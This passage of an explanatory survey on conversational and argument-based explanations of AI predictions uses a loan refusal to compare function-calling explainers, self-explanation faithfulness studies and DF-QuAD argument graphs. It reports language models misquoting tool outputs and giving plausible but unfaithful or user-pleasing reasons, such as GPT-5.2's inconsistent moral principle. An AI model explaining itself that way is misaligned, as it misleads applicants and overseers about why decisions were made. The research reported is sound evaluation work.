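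SimXAI also drops the templates. A language model with eight billion parameters, already trained to call functions, chooses the function, fills in its arguments and writes the reply. Developers describe each of the 11 functions in a few lines that cover its purpose, inputs and output. One function returns the prediction. Six explain the predictive model's general behaviour, why it made a prediction, why it did not make another, how to get a different result, how to keep the same one, and what would happen if the input changed. The other four describe the predictive model's performance, data, design and output.

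SimXAI does not supply the explanations themselves. The bank would connect the functions to its own scoring model, SHAP software and counterfactual search. The two designs compare as follows:

| | Trained parser and templates | One language model with functions |
|---|---|---|
| Resolving "it" | Rules retrieve the last case, group or analysis | The model uses the whole conversation |
| Adding a kind of question | A new operation, training questions and a template | A new function and a description of it |
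| Wording the reply | Stiff, but cannot misquote the result | Natural, but can misquote the result or add to it |
| Handling an unexpected question | Often fails or asks the user to rephrase | May answer without calling any function |

The last row matters most to the applicant. If they ask, "Was my income too low?", a language model that replies without calling the functions might answer yes, although income raised the score. The bank could reduce this risk by blocking any reply about a particular score unless the software has called a function.

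*ECHO* (Vanbrabant, Eerlings and colleagues, 2025) lets the user step in earlier. It shows which functions it plans to run, and the user can change the plan before they run. The researchers found that a single planner often chose too many functions, too few, or irrelevant ones, so ECHO merges several plans. In an example about a man's risk of heart disease, each plan came with a plausible justification, but only one would have led to a correct answer.

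A developer at the bank could probably spot a bad plan, but the applicant could not be expected to. ECHO also lets users check the inputs to a prediction before it runs, which would suit the applicant better because anyone can see whether the software has changed their debt ratio or income.

### How well SimXAI performs

The researchers tested how often SimXAI chose the right function in four settings:

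| Test | Questions | Right function |
|---|---|---|
| Single questions | 462 | 86% |
| Short conversations | 26 | 88% |
| Long conversations about a model that classifies sentiment | 40 | 92.5% |
| Long conversations about a model that predicts heart rate | 31 | 96% |

They suggest that accuracy rises because earlier messages help the language model interpret a question. But GPT-5.1 wrote the long conversations, sometimes after being given descriptions of the 11 functions, so its questions may have been easier to match to a function.

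The score also counts only the choice of function. If SimXAI picked the what-if function for the applicant's question but wrongly changed their income, the test would still count that as correct. So these figures are not comparable with TalkToModel's 63.5% to 76.8%, which count a command as correct only if all of it is right. In a separate test of questions that depended on earlier messages, SimXAI used those messages properly in 90.9% of replies about sentiment and 94.7% of replies about heart rate.

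Response-to-tool faithfulness is how accurately a reply reports the output of the function called to answer the question. In a test with 71 question-and-answer pairs, human annotators rated it at 93.6% for sentiment and 91.5% for heart rate. Between 6% and 9% of the replies misreported the output or added something it did not support. That error rate is high for a bank that must give accurate reasons, and templates would avoid most of these errors.

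The researchers also had a language model judge the replies, and it agreed with the human annotation about 90% of the time. They call this promising, but approving every reply would have given at least 91.5% agreement, so the result doesn't show that the language model can detect unfaithful replies.

For their user study, the researchers replaced TalkToModel's conversational layer with SimXAI and kept the same diabetes model and explanation methods. Thirty lay people used both versions, in random order, and had nine questions to answer with each:

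| | Original TalkToModel | TalkToModel with SimXAI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, leaving out "unable to answer" | 59.0% | 92.1% |
| Correct answers, counting "unable to answer" as wrong | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Turns in the conversation | 12.4 | 10.0 |
| Minutes in the conversation | 7.4 | 5.8 |
| Rating for keeping track of context, out of 5 | 3.13 | 4.37 |

The differences in accuracy are large and statistically significant, and 24 of the 30 participants preferred SimXAI. But participants could use the chatbot while answering, and it could look up the answers, such as the highest glucose value in the data, the most important feature for a patient, or the prediction if a value changed. The study therefore measured how well people could find information, not what they understood or remembered afterwards. A participant could correctly report that glucose was the most important feature without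 knowing what "important" meant.

The study also doesn't show how much of SimXAI's gain came from its design. SimXAI's language model was larger than the ones TalkToModel uses to interpret questions, and some of the study's questions deliberately required follow-ups, which TalkToModel handles poorly. In TalkToModel's original user study, healthcare workers using the same interface were right on 91.8% of the questions they answered, so its 59.0% accuracy here may be partly due to harder questions or different participants.

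### Three ways for a reply to be wrong

A fluent reply can be wrong because of the function call, the wording or the explanation method. The bank would need a different check for each:

| Error | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The software calls the wrong function or uses the wrong arguments | The applicant asks about a debt ratio of 35%, and the software changes their income | Compare the question with the recorded function call |
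| The reply misstates the output | The function returns 0.48 for a debt ratio of 40%, and the reply says this would have been enough | Compare the reply with the recorded output |
| The explanation method misdescribes the model | To save time, the what-if function extends a straight line through the scores at 45% and 35%, and returns 0.64 for a debt ratio of 25%. The model would give 0.60 | Run the scoring model itself |

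A chatbot that passed on the 0.64 figure would have perfect response-to-tool faithfulness and still mislead the applicant. SimXAI's evaluation does not cover such errors because it takes the explanation methods as given. A reply can also pass all three checks without answering the applicant's question, if that question is outside the explanation's scope.

In the sentiment tests, SimXAI chose the right function 92.5% of the time and reported the output faithfully 93.6% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, about 87% of replies get both right. That figure doesn't count errors from passing the wrong arguments to the function or from a faulty explanation method.

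### When a language model explains its own answer

Suppose the bank replaced its scoring model with a language model that reads each application and decides whether to approve it. When the applicant asks why it refused them, the language model cites their short credit history. This time there is no function output to compare the reply with. The same model produced both the decision and the reason, and the reason may just be the kind of thing people write about refused loans.

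LLMCheckup handles the case where the language model itself makes the predictions that users ask about. It offers the model's own explanations alongside feature attributions, some of which software calculates from the model's internals. The bank could do the same only with a model whose internals it can access, which rules out many commercial models.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper, gives three reasons to doubt a language model's explanations of its own decisions. The model has no access to the internal processes that generate its output. Asking for an explanation may change the decision being explained. The model may also give a coherent but misleading reason because it tends to invent facts or try to please the user.

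*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models' explanations of their own answers are informative. Eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, received short descriptions of cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease or a person who might earn more than $50,000 a year. Each model gave an answer and an explanation. Five other language models then predicted its answer to a case that differed in one or two features, first without the explanation and then with it. A faithful explanation should make the prediction easier.

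The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieves:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if the predictions were 70% accurate without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain would be 0.09 / 0.30, or 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. Self-explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that gave the same answer, even when those models were stronger. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models have some information about themselves that an outsider lacks. This weakens the first objection in *From Plausible to Actionable*, although a model could have information about its general tendencies without having access to how it reached a particular answer.

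The explanations still provided less than half of the possible improvement, and between 5% and 15% of them were so misleading that all five predictions were wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men rather than swerve into four women, and explained that its principle was not to take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve into the men.

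A larger model does not reliably solve the problem. Explanations improved with size within one family of openly available models, but Mayne and colleagues found no clear trend among commercial ones. Of two 2025 studies they cite, Siegel and colleagues found that larger models gave more faithful explanations, while Matton and colleagues found the reverse.

Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, tested a type of self-explanation that is easier to check. They asked ten openly available models to classify a text, make the smallest edit that would change their answer, and then classify the edited text. An explanation counted as faithful if the answer did change. In this test, the success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size.

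In one version of the test, the models first named the main reasons for their answer and then edited those parts of the text. Their edits were smaller and more closely matched the passages people had marked as important, but changed the answer less often. The prompt thus made the explanations more plausible but less faithful. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that developers should test such explanations rather than assume they are reliable.

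A language model's explanation of another model's prediction deserves even less trust, unless it reports the output of an explanation method. InterroLang includes short written reasons for its text classifiers' predictions, but a separate language model wrote them. In the user study by Feldhus and colleagues, users rated these reasons helpful 62.5% of the time, compared with 42.3% for feature attributions, even though only the attributions were computed from the classifier.

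The bank can often avoid relying on a self-explanation. *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which tests tools for predicting how a language model would respond to changed circumstances, notes that anyone with access to the model could make the change and see the result. If the bank's language model told the applicant that a debt ratio of 35% would have won approval, the bank could change the ratio to 35% and run the application again, several times if the answers varied. To test whether the short credit history was the main reason for the refusal, the bank would also have to vary the other features and compare their effects, as explanation methods do.

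## How a prediction becomes arguments that a user can challenge

A conversational explainer can tell the loan applicant why they scored 0.42, but if they reply that the bank's records are incomplete, it has no method for working out what difference that makes. An argument graph provides a method by assigning a numerical strength to each reason for and against approval. When someone adds an objection, a formula recalculates the strength of the case for approval.

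### Arguments, attacks and supports

Argument graphs build on Phan Minh Dung's 1995 framework, which consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which. The wording of the arguments doesn't affect which ones are accepted. Čyras and colleagues describe several procedures for deciding which arguments to accept. A widely used one, called grounded semantics, starts by accepting every argument that has no attackers. It then rejects every argument that those attack, accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these steps until nothing changes.

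Suppose the bank treats "approve the loan" as one argument, and the short credit history and the debt ratio as two arguments that attack it. Nothing attacks those two, so the procedure accepts both and rejects "approve". If the applicant then shows that the bank's record of their credit history is incomplete, this new argument defeats the one about the short history. The procedure still rejects "approve", because one undefeated attacker is enough and the debt ratio remains. The applicant's income makes no difference, since the framework cannot represent reasons in favour.

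Bipolar argumentation, a later framework, adds a second relation, support, to the attacks in this example. Quantitative bipolar argumentation also gives each argument a base score, usually between 0 and 1, which is its strength before anyone considers the arguments for and against it. In symbols, an argument graph is ⟨A, R⁻, R⁺, τ⟩, where A is the set of arguments, R⁻ is the set of attacks, R⁺ is the set of supports and τ gives each argument its base score. A formula called a gradual semantics uses these to calculate each argument's final strength, and researchers have proposed several such formulas.

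### The loan refusal as an argument graph

For the refused application, suppose the bank gives "approve" a base score of 0.60, the average applicant's score. Someone at the bank also weights each reason by judgment, giving 0.40 to the short credit history, 0.20 to the debt ratio and 0.30 to income.

```
Short credit history (0.40) --attacks---> |
Debt ratio           (0.20) --attacks---> |  "Approve" (0.60)
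Income               (0.30) --supports--> |
```

One of the most popular formulas is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate". It first combines all the attackers of an argument into one number, *a*, and all its supporters into another, *s*. Strengths v₁ to vₙ combine as

1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

The same calculation gives the chance that at least one of several independent events happens. Two attackers together are at least as strong as either alone, but their combined strength never exceeds 1. If an argument has no attackers, the combined strength of its attackers is 0, and the same rule applies to supporters.

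The formula then adjusts the base score, *b*:

- if *a* is at least *s*, the strength is b − b(a − s)
- if *s* is greater, the strength is b + (1 − b)(s − a)

If the attacks on an argument are stronger than its support, the argument loses a fraction of its base score. If the support is stronger, its score rises from the base score by a fraction of the gap between the base score and 1.

For the applicant, the combined attack is 1 − 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.52 and the support is 0.30. Attack exceeds support by 0.22, so "approve" falls to 0.60 − 0.60 × 0.22 = 0.468. This is below the bank's threshold of 0.50, so the bank refuses the application.

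Now the applicant objects that three years of repayments are missing from the bank's records. The bank finds the evidence fairly convincing and gives this objection a strength of 0.75. The objection attacks the argument about the short history, and the calculation runs again from there:

| | Before the objection | After the objection |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 0.40 | 0.40 − 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.10 |
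| Combined attack on "approve" | 0.52 | 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.28 |
| Support for "approve" | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Strength of "approve" | 0.468 | 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.608 |
| Decision | Refuse | Approve |

A much weaker objection would have been enough. Any strength above about 0.17 would have raised "approve" past 0.50, so the bank could doubt the applicant's evidence considerably and still get the same answer.

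### What the graph does not show

The graph gives "approve" a score of 0.468, while the scoring model gives 0.42. Both lead to a refusal, but the graph does so only because the person who chose its base scores happened to choose suitable ones. Using the SHAP shares as base scores would not have made the graph more faithful. With shares of 0.20 and 0.10 against approval and 0.12 in favour, the combined attack would be 0.28. Subtracting the support of 0.12 leaves 0.16, so "approve" would end at 0.60 − 0.60 × 0.16 = 0.504, which is an approval. The result differs from the scoring model's because SHAP shares add up to the score, whereas DF-QuAD multiplies.

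The rise to 0.608 came from the objection's change to the graph. The scoring model has not processed the missing records, so the rise does not show that the model would approve the loan. To find out, the bank has to check the records, add the three years to the application and run the model again. The new score could be above or below 0.50.

The result also depends on the formula. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) compares DF-QuAD with two others. Under DF-QuAD, a single attacker with a strength close to 1 drives an argument almost to 0, whatever its base score. The quadratic energy formula subtracts the total attack from the total support and squares the difference, which shrinks the effect of small imbalances. The Euler-based formula is the most conservative of the three. For the applicant's graph they give these strengths:

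| Formula | "Approve" before the objection | After the objection |
|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.468 | 0.608 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.550 | 0.586 |
| Euler-based | 0.557 | 0.572 |

With either of the other two formulas, the graph would have shown the loan as approved from the start, contradicting the model it was supposed to explain. A bank therefore has to choose a formula and test it against the model before showing anyone a graph.

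Researchers usually compare formulas by their general properties. *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024) defines two properties for contestability, which means that a user can challenge a result and get it corrected. The first is that raising the base score of an argument that favours a claim must not weaken the claim. The second is that adding such an argument must not weaken it either. Likewise, adding an argument against the claim, or raising the base score of one, must not strengthen the claim. An argument favours the claim if an even number of attacks lies between them, so the applicant's objection, which attacks an attacker, favours approval.

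DF-QuAD has both properties, but they guarantee only that a good objection will do no harm, so it may still have no effect. If the bank had given the debt ratio a strength of 1, the combined attack would be 1 however weak the other attacker became, and "approve" would be 0.18 both before and after the objection. A stricter property, which requires that a stronger set of arguments make a real difference, rules out most such cases. According to *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026), quadratic energy has this property and DF-QuAD lacks it.

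Neither property stops people from manipulating the graph. If the applicant entered the argument about their income again in different words, the support would rise from 0.30 to 1 − 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.51. This would raise "Approve" to 0.594 and turn the refusal into an approval. Someone therefore has to check that each new argument is true and distinct from the others.

### When a graph matches the model

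Some argument graphs reproduce a model's output exactly. Čyras and colleagues call an argumentative explanation intrinsic when the system itself reaches its output through arguments, as in a method that classifies the outcomes of legislation by treating past cases as arguments for and against each result. A complete explanation translates another kind of system into an equivalent graph. For example, researchers have translated PageRank, which scores web pages by the links between them, into a graph whose argument strengths are the PageRank scores. An approximate explanation represents only part of the system. One for a recommender system labels the connections between films and their features as attacks if they lower a predicted rating and as supports if they raise it.

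The applicant's graph is approximate, and a loose approximation at that, because a person chose its numbers.

Certain neural networks allow a complete translation, as Potyka (2020) shows in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*. The networks in question, multilayer perceptrons, consist of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds them up along with a constant and squeezes the total into a range, here from 0 to 1. To read the network as an argument graph, one treats each unit as an argument, each positive weight as a support and each negative weight as an attack. The constant determines the base score *b*. The strength of an argument is then

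1 / (1 + ((1 − b) / b) × e^(−Σ w·s))

where the sum runs over its attackers and supporters, *s* is the strength of each and *w* is the weight of its connection. This is the network's own calculation in different notation, so the match is exact. It would not be exact if one applied DF-QuAD to the same graph.

An exact graph may still explain very little. Potyka concedes that the networks remain hard to understand because they are so large and densely connected. Their units also have no ready-made meaning, so an applicant could learn that unit 17 attacks unit 40 without learning what either one stands for. Rago describes work by Ayoobi and colleagues that thins out a network before translating it. The resulting explanations were more faithful than those of the methods they compared it with, but the thinned network differs from the original. In 2024 Rago knew of no such translation for transformers,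 the type of network behind large language models.

A graph could also represent the bank's gradient boosting model exactly. Each tree would be one argument for or against approval, and the formula would add up the trees' outputs as the model does. But the graph would have several hundred arguments, so it would be no easier to read than the trees themselves.

If the bank prefers a short graph, it can at least measure how much the graph differs from the model. It could use a fixed procedure to build graphs for 1,000 past applicants and count how often the graph and the model reach different decisions. It should then change some of the inputs, such as the length of the credit history, and check whether the outputs of the graph and the model move in the same direction. The second test matters more because the graph is meant to show what a challenge would change.

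### Language models that argue

Another way to get a match is to compute the decision from the graph. Freedman and colleagues' 2024 system does this to judge whether a statement is true. A language model writes one argument for the statement and one against it, and in a larger version also writes an argument for and against each of those. The language model then gives every argument a base score, and DF-QuAD computes the statement's strength. The system answers "true" if the strength is above 0.5.

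In one case the system wrongly called a statement false because the language model had given a fallacious opposing argument a score of 0.9. When the researchers lowered that score to 0.5, the answer changed to "true". With an ordinary chatbot, a user could only send another message, which might not improve the reply.

The graph is a faithful explanation only in the sense that the answer follows from the arguments and their scores. It does not explain why the language model wrote those arguments or gave a score of 0.9. If the bank replaced its scoring model with such a system, the applicant could see that a score of 0.40 for their short history had led to the refusal, but not where the 0.40 came from. Vasileiou and colleagues want each argument to link to the passage of source text behind it, which would at least let people check whether an argument has any evidence.

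Much of the system's accuracy seems to come from the language model's initial opinion of a statement, which no argument in the graph explains. On 500 medical statements, GPT-4o was right 85% of the time when the researchers asked it directly whether each one was true. The version with one argument on each side was right 83% of the time when GPT-4o also gave the statement itself a base score, but 74% when the statement started from a neutral 0.5, so that only the arguments could decide. Most of the other language models also did worse from a neutral start.

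A later system, described in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2026), addresses this by training the language model to argue. The statement always starts with a strength of 0.5, and each side can have any number of arguments. The answer is "false" if the final strength is one third or less, "true" if it is two thirds or more, and "uncertain" in between. Training adjusts how the language model scores arguments so that DF-QuAD arrives at the right answer more often.

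On 750 statements, the best trained argumentative version was right 67.7% of the time, compared with 58.5% without training and 65.9% for the same language model trained to answer directly. On 1,746 real-world claims, the best argumentative version reached 47.1% and the best direct one 48.5%, averaged over the three possible answers. Making the answers inspectable thus did little harm to performance on these tests. But the arguments come from the language model's memory and are not tied to outside evidence.

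Training also changed what the scores mean. The researchers had GPT-5 write sets of four arguments in descending order of quality and checked whether the scores followed that order. The rank correlation was 0.88 before training and 0.71 for the version that was most accurate on the 750 statements. Additional training on the order raised the correlation to 0.92, but accuracy on those statements fell to 58.4%. A user will probably read a score of 0.9 as a judgement of the argument's quality, but in the most accurate version the score is partly a value that training adjusted to make the final answers correct.

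### Finding the change that would reverse the result

An applicant who wants to challenge a graph may not know which changes would affect the outcome. In *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026) propose a search for such changes. A strength-change explanation is a set of new base scores that would put certain arguments in a desired order of final strength. The user specifies which base scores may change, and an optimal explanation changes them by the smallest total amount. In the paper's credit example, one argument stands for accepting an application and another for rejecting it. The search looks for changes to the base scores of two intermediate arguments that would make acceptance stronger than rejection.

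The invented applicant needs "approve" to be at least as strong as a fixed argument with a strength of 0.50. Changing one base score at a time in the original graph would require the following:

| Argument | Current base score | Base score needed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.30 | 0.354 | 0.054 |
| Short credit history | 0.40 | 0.333 | 0.067 |
| Debt ratio | 0.20 | 0.111 | 0.089 |

The smallest change is to income, although the applicant's complaint is about their credit history. This resembles a counterfactual explanation, but differs in what the applicant can do with it. In the scoring model's counterfactual, the applicant lowers their debt ratio to 35%, which they can try to do. A base score of 0.354 for income means that the bank would have to give the applicant's income more weight, but it does not correspond to any particular salary. The applicant still has to find a reason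 why the bank should make that change.

Sometimes no explanation exists, for example when the arguments that the search may change have no path to the outcome. Kampik and colleagues tested their search on randomly generated graphs rather than real decisions. The graphs had the layered structure of a neural network, and there were 100 for each of four sizes. The search succeeded for 99% to 100% of the graphs when it could change every base score, 24% to 87% when it could change only those in the intermediate layers, and 0% to 3% when it could change only those in the first layer. In a neural network, the first layer holds the inputs, which are usually the only part that an applicant can influence. Some of the failures may be graphs with no solution, and in others the search may have got stuck.

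People can also accept that a reason is true but dispute its relevance. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025) represents this by giving each attack and support a weight between 0 and 1. A base score measures how far one believes an argument, and a weight measures how much the argument bears on the question. Suppose the applicant admits that their history is short but persuades the bank that it should count only half as much. The attack from the history then drops from 0.40 to 0.20, and "approve" rises to 0.564.

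Yin and colleagues' program calculates how sensitive the outcome is to each weight, then adjusts the weights step by step until the outcome reaches a target. It works well on artificial graphs. But weights aren't justified just because they produce a chosen result. A bank could use the program to justify a refusal as easily as an applicant could use it to seek an approval.

### Correcting a fact, disputing a reason and changing the model

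In the graph, the applicant's claim about missing records is an attack on the argument from credit history. So is the claim that they repaid loans abroad for ten years. If the bank gives both a strength of 0.75, both raise "approve" to 0.608. Yet they ask the bank to do different things, and a demand to change the model asks for something else again:

| Challenge | The applicant's version | What the bank has to do | Who else it affects |
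|---|---|---|---|
| Correct a fact | Three years of my credit history are missing | Check the records, correct the input and run the same model again | Nobody, unless other records have the same gap |
| Dispute a reason | My history here is short, but I repaid loans abroad for ten years | Let a person decide whether the reason should count in this case. The model's score stays at 0.42 | Nobody directly, though similar applicants may ask for the same treatment |
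| Change the model | The model should take foreign loans into account for everyone | Collect the data, train a new model and test it | Every later applicant |

Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues (2024), in *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation*, use slightly different categories, separating challenges to an output, to the reasoning behind it and to the model as a whole. They set aside challenges to the input as trivial, because correcting an input does not require altering the model. That makes sense for a theory of how models should change, but an applicant can be refused a loan because of a wrong record as well as a bad rule.

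Their own example also concerns a loan. A model refuses anyone without continuous employment, defined as having taken no career breaks. An applicant who took parental leave could object to the refusal even if they were given no explanation. A feature attribution would show them that their career breaks counted against them. Seeing the rule itself would let them make the stronger objection that it penalises people for taking parental leave. A regulator who read the rule could contest it on behalf of everyone, without waiting for an applicant to be refused.

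Leofante and colleagues conclude that a contestable system needs more than explanations. The person challenging it needs grounds for the challenge, both sides need a way to interact, and the system needs a method of redress, such as adding an exception for parental leave. The bank's scoring model has no such method, so winning an argument in the graph would not change the model.

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes ArgEval, a system in which a successful challenge can carry over to later cases. ArgEval recommends treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads clinical guidelines and writes a general argument graph for each treatment. Every argument has a condition, such as a threshold for how well the patient can function in daily life. For a particular patient, ArgEval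 removes the arguments whose conditions the patient does not meet and applies DF-QuAD to the rest.

Earlier argumentative systems built a new graph for each case, so a correction applied only to that case. Dejl and colleagues call this local contestability. In ArgEval, when a doctor corrects an argument in the general graph, the recommendation changes for every future patient who meets that argument's condition. Dejl and colleagues call this global contestability, and they report that a correction prompted by one case substantially improved the system's performance.

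ArgEval was tested on 360 fictional patients and nine treatments, using labels from rules that an oncologist helped write. The best version matched 88.2% of the labels, and the same language model without arguments matched 86.3%. The worst version, which used a different language model, matched only 44.3%. An error in a general graph affects every patient the graph applies to, which may explain why the versions differ so much. The scoring was also generous, because a strength between 0.25 and 0.75 usually counted as correct for two of the three labels ("recommended", "maybe recommended" and "not recommended").

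Global contestability also makes mistaken challenges more harmful. A loan applicant should be able to correct their own records and dispute the reasons in their own case, but the bank can't let each applicant change the rules for later applicants. It could instead collect disputes about the same reason and pass them to the people responsible for the model. If many applicants mention loans repaid abroad, the bank has a reason to gather data on such loans and check whether they predict repayment.

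### Rules for the exchange

A graph determines what an objection changes once it is added, but not who may object, which questions the other side must answer or when the discussion is over. Researchers write these rules as dialogue protocols, also called dialogue games. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) reviews several of these protocols before presenting a new one.

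In Walton's explanation dialogue, the explainer tells the explainee why something happened to fill gaps in the explainee's knowledge. The dialogue succeeds if the explainer passes on their understanding to the explainee. Arioua and colleagues extended it with a list of everything the explainee does not yet understand, and the explanation is complete when the list is empty. They also allowed the participants to argue to resolve contradictions between their beliefs.

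Madumal and colleagues derived a protocol from patterns they found in explanatory dialogues from various domains, some between people and some between people and software agents. It too lets the explainee argue about an explanation. The dialogue closes when the explainee says that they are satisfied and the explainer acknowledges this. Requiring both steps prevents one side from ending the conversation alone, but it can't detect a misunderstanding that neither side has noticed.

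In Prakken and Ratsma's protocol, two players argue from past cases. The proponent defends a model's output by citing a similar case from the training data that had the same outcome. The opponent can cite a counterexample or point out differences between the two cases. The explanation succeeds if the proponent can win against every possible reply. For example, the bank might cite an earlier applicant with a two-year credit history and a debt ratio of 44% who did not get a loan. The refused applicant might answer that they earn much more than that person did. Such a dialogue can show that a refusal is consistent with past decisions. It does not reveal how the model reached the score, and Prakken and Ratsma do not intend it to. The bank could also win by citing past decisions that were unfair.

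Rago, Li and Toni's argumentative exchanges connect dialogue directly to argument graphs. The machine and the person each have a graph, and they exchange arguments when the two graphs lead to conflicting conclusions. In the loan case, "approve" has a strength of 0.468 in the bank's graph and might have a strength of 0.80 in the applicant's. The bank cites the short history, the applicant replies with the missing records, and the strength of "approve" in the bank's graph rises to 0.608. Both sides now favour approval, so the conflict is resolved. The framework can also represent cognitive biases, such as giving too little weight to arguments against one's existing beliefs. However, it needs an estimate of the person's graph, and the bank would have to guess most of the applicant's.

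Shaheen and colleagues designed an inquiry protocol for medical experts, who may be people or software agents. The participants look for an answer together instead of defending opposite sides. The protocol distinguishes three requests that "why?" could mean. Participants ask for an explanation if they accept a statement but don't know why it is true, a justification if they don't accept it, and a clarification if they don't understand one of its terms.

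The loan applicant could make all three requests about one sentence in the bank's letter. "Why did my debt ratio lower the score?" is a request for an explanation, which SHAP or an ICE curve can help provide. "Why should a car loan count against me?" is a request for a justification, which has to come from the bank's lending policy or its repayment data. "What is a debt ratio?" is a request for a clarification.

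In the sample dialogue, three experts discuss a 48-year-old woman with fatigue, weight gain and dry skin. A psychologist suggests depression. When a general practitioner asks for a justification, the psychologist says the symptoms are typical. An endocrinologist argues for an underactive thyroid instead, citing the dry skin and a family history of autoimmune disease, and the group agrees on blood tests. Two of the experts then want to close the discussion, but the psychologist refuses because nobody has responded to a proposal for one further test. The endocrinologist explains why that test is unnecessary at this stage. The psychologist accepts the reason, and all three then agree to stop.

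The protocol records these moves so that a patient or another doctor can later trace the reasons for the recommendation. Dialogue games also require participants to stay consistent with what they have already said. Under such rules, a bank that cited an applicant's credit history could not later cite their income without withdrawing the first reason. It also could not close the case before answering the claim about the missing records.

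## Do reasons for and against help people judge a prediction?

An argument graph calculates a strength from the reasons for and against a prediction, but a bank could also show those reasons to a person, usually a loan officer, and let them weigh the reasons. Several experiments have tested this kind of support, but they measured different things. People may like seeing both sides without understanding the model any better. They may also understand it and still decide badly, or decide well with help but learn nothing they could use without it.

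### Evaluative AI

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) objects to software that recommends an answer and then explains it. He compares it to a friend called Bluster, who always tells you what to decide and why. Another friend, Prudence, asks what you are considering and gives you evidence for and against it, but rarely offers an opinion. Miller calls software that works like Prudence evaluative AI.

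Miller argues that a recommendation makes people fixate on one option, and that an explanation doesn't undo this because it defends the same option. A loan officer who wanted to approve an applicant the model had rejected could ask why the model disagreed, but wouldn't learn the reasons for approval. He also cites experiments in which most people paid little attention to explanations. Some then followed wrong recommendations, and others ignored right ones.

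His alternative draws on research into how experts decide. Experts use intuition to pick a few likely options and then look for evidence about each. In one study he cites, trainee anaesthetists did best when they jumped to an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better.

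Miller's example is a screen for diagnosing a skin lesion. The software highlights three likely diagnoses out of seven possible ones, without recommending any. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, the screen shows that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support this diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent colour change count against it. The doctor can examine the other diagnoses in the same way before deciding.

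For the invented loan applicant, the officer would see neither the score of 0.42 nor a recommendation to refuse. Selecting an option would bring up one row of this table:

| Option | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Income | Short credit history, debt ratio of 45% |
| Refuse | Short credit history, debt ratio of 45% | Income |

The second row only mirrors the first, so the design offers less here than it does with several diagnoses. If the screen also gave the SHAP values, an officer who knew the average score could add the values to it and recover the model's prediction. The design does let the officer add evidence that the model lacks, such as the loans the applicant repaid abroad. Miller wants the record of a decision to include such evidence.

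He intends evaluative AI for important decisions where a person is accountable and has time to think. He accepts that recommendations may work better for decisions at scale, which would include a bank's decisions on thousands of small loans a day. He wrote a position paper and reports no experiment in it. He did ask the audience at a talk which friend they would prefer, and only three of more than 100 people chose Bluster, but their preference doesn't show which kind of help improves decisions.

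### Ranking the options with an argument graph

Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) proposed a formal basis for the idea in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*. They treat the options, called hypotheses, and the pieces of evidence as arguments in a weighted argument graph. The strengths calculated from the graph are used to rank the hypotheses by how plausible the evidence makes them.

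Evidence can also bear on other evidence, and hypotheses on other hypotheses. In the paper's medical example, symptoms support or attack diagnoses, which support or attack treatments. When every item starts at 0.5 and every link has full weight, antivirals and antibiotics tie at 0.40, ahead of a bronchodilator at 0.31. In the loan case, the applicant's missing records could attack the evidence about their short credit history, and a plain two-column list cannot represent that attack.

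Yin and colleagues set out seven principles for such rankings. Adding evidence for an option must never lower its rank. Changes that keep the evidence for and against in balance must not affect the ranking. Two options with the same evidence must rank equally. If two options have the same evidence against them, the one with more support must not rank lower. Several existing formulas meet these four requirements. A ranking should also be robust to small changes in the evidence, but the researchers don't know whether existing formulas guarantee this. Finally, users should be able to understand the ranking and challenge it.

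Miller warned in 2023 that showing the probability of each option might make people fixate on the likeliest one, and a ranking carries some of the same risk because it also puts one option first. Yin and colleagues describe the ranking as the system's preferences given the evidence, not as a final decision, but they did not test whether users would treat it that way. They also assume that someone has already built the graph correctly, and they acknowledge that building it is a major bottleneck.

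Other work presents software, such as the tool in *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024), which shows evidence for and against skin cancer diagnoses. *Supporting Data-Frame Dynamics in AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) presents a prototype in which the user can move a piece of evidence from the supporting group to the contradicting one. Rago, Li and Toni simulated the people in their argumentative exchanges. A handful of experiments test whether two-sided evidence improves human decisions.

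### Do people decide better?

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built their test on a measure called weight of evidence. For an option *h* and a feature *x*, it is

woe(h | x) = log [ P(x | h) / P(x | not h) ]

Suppose 20% of borrowers who repaid their loans had a short credit history, compared with 40% of those who defaulted. The weight of a short history as evidence for "will repay" is then log(0.20 / 0.40), or −0.69 with natural logarithms. A negative weight counts against the option, and a positive one counts for it.

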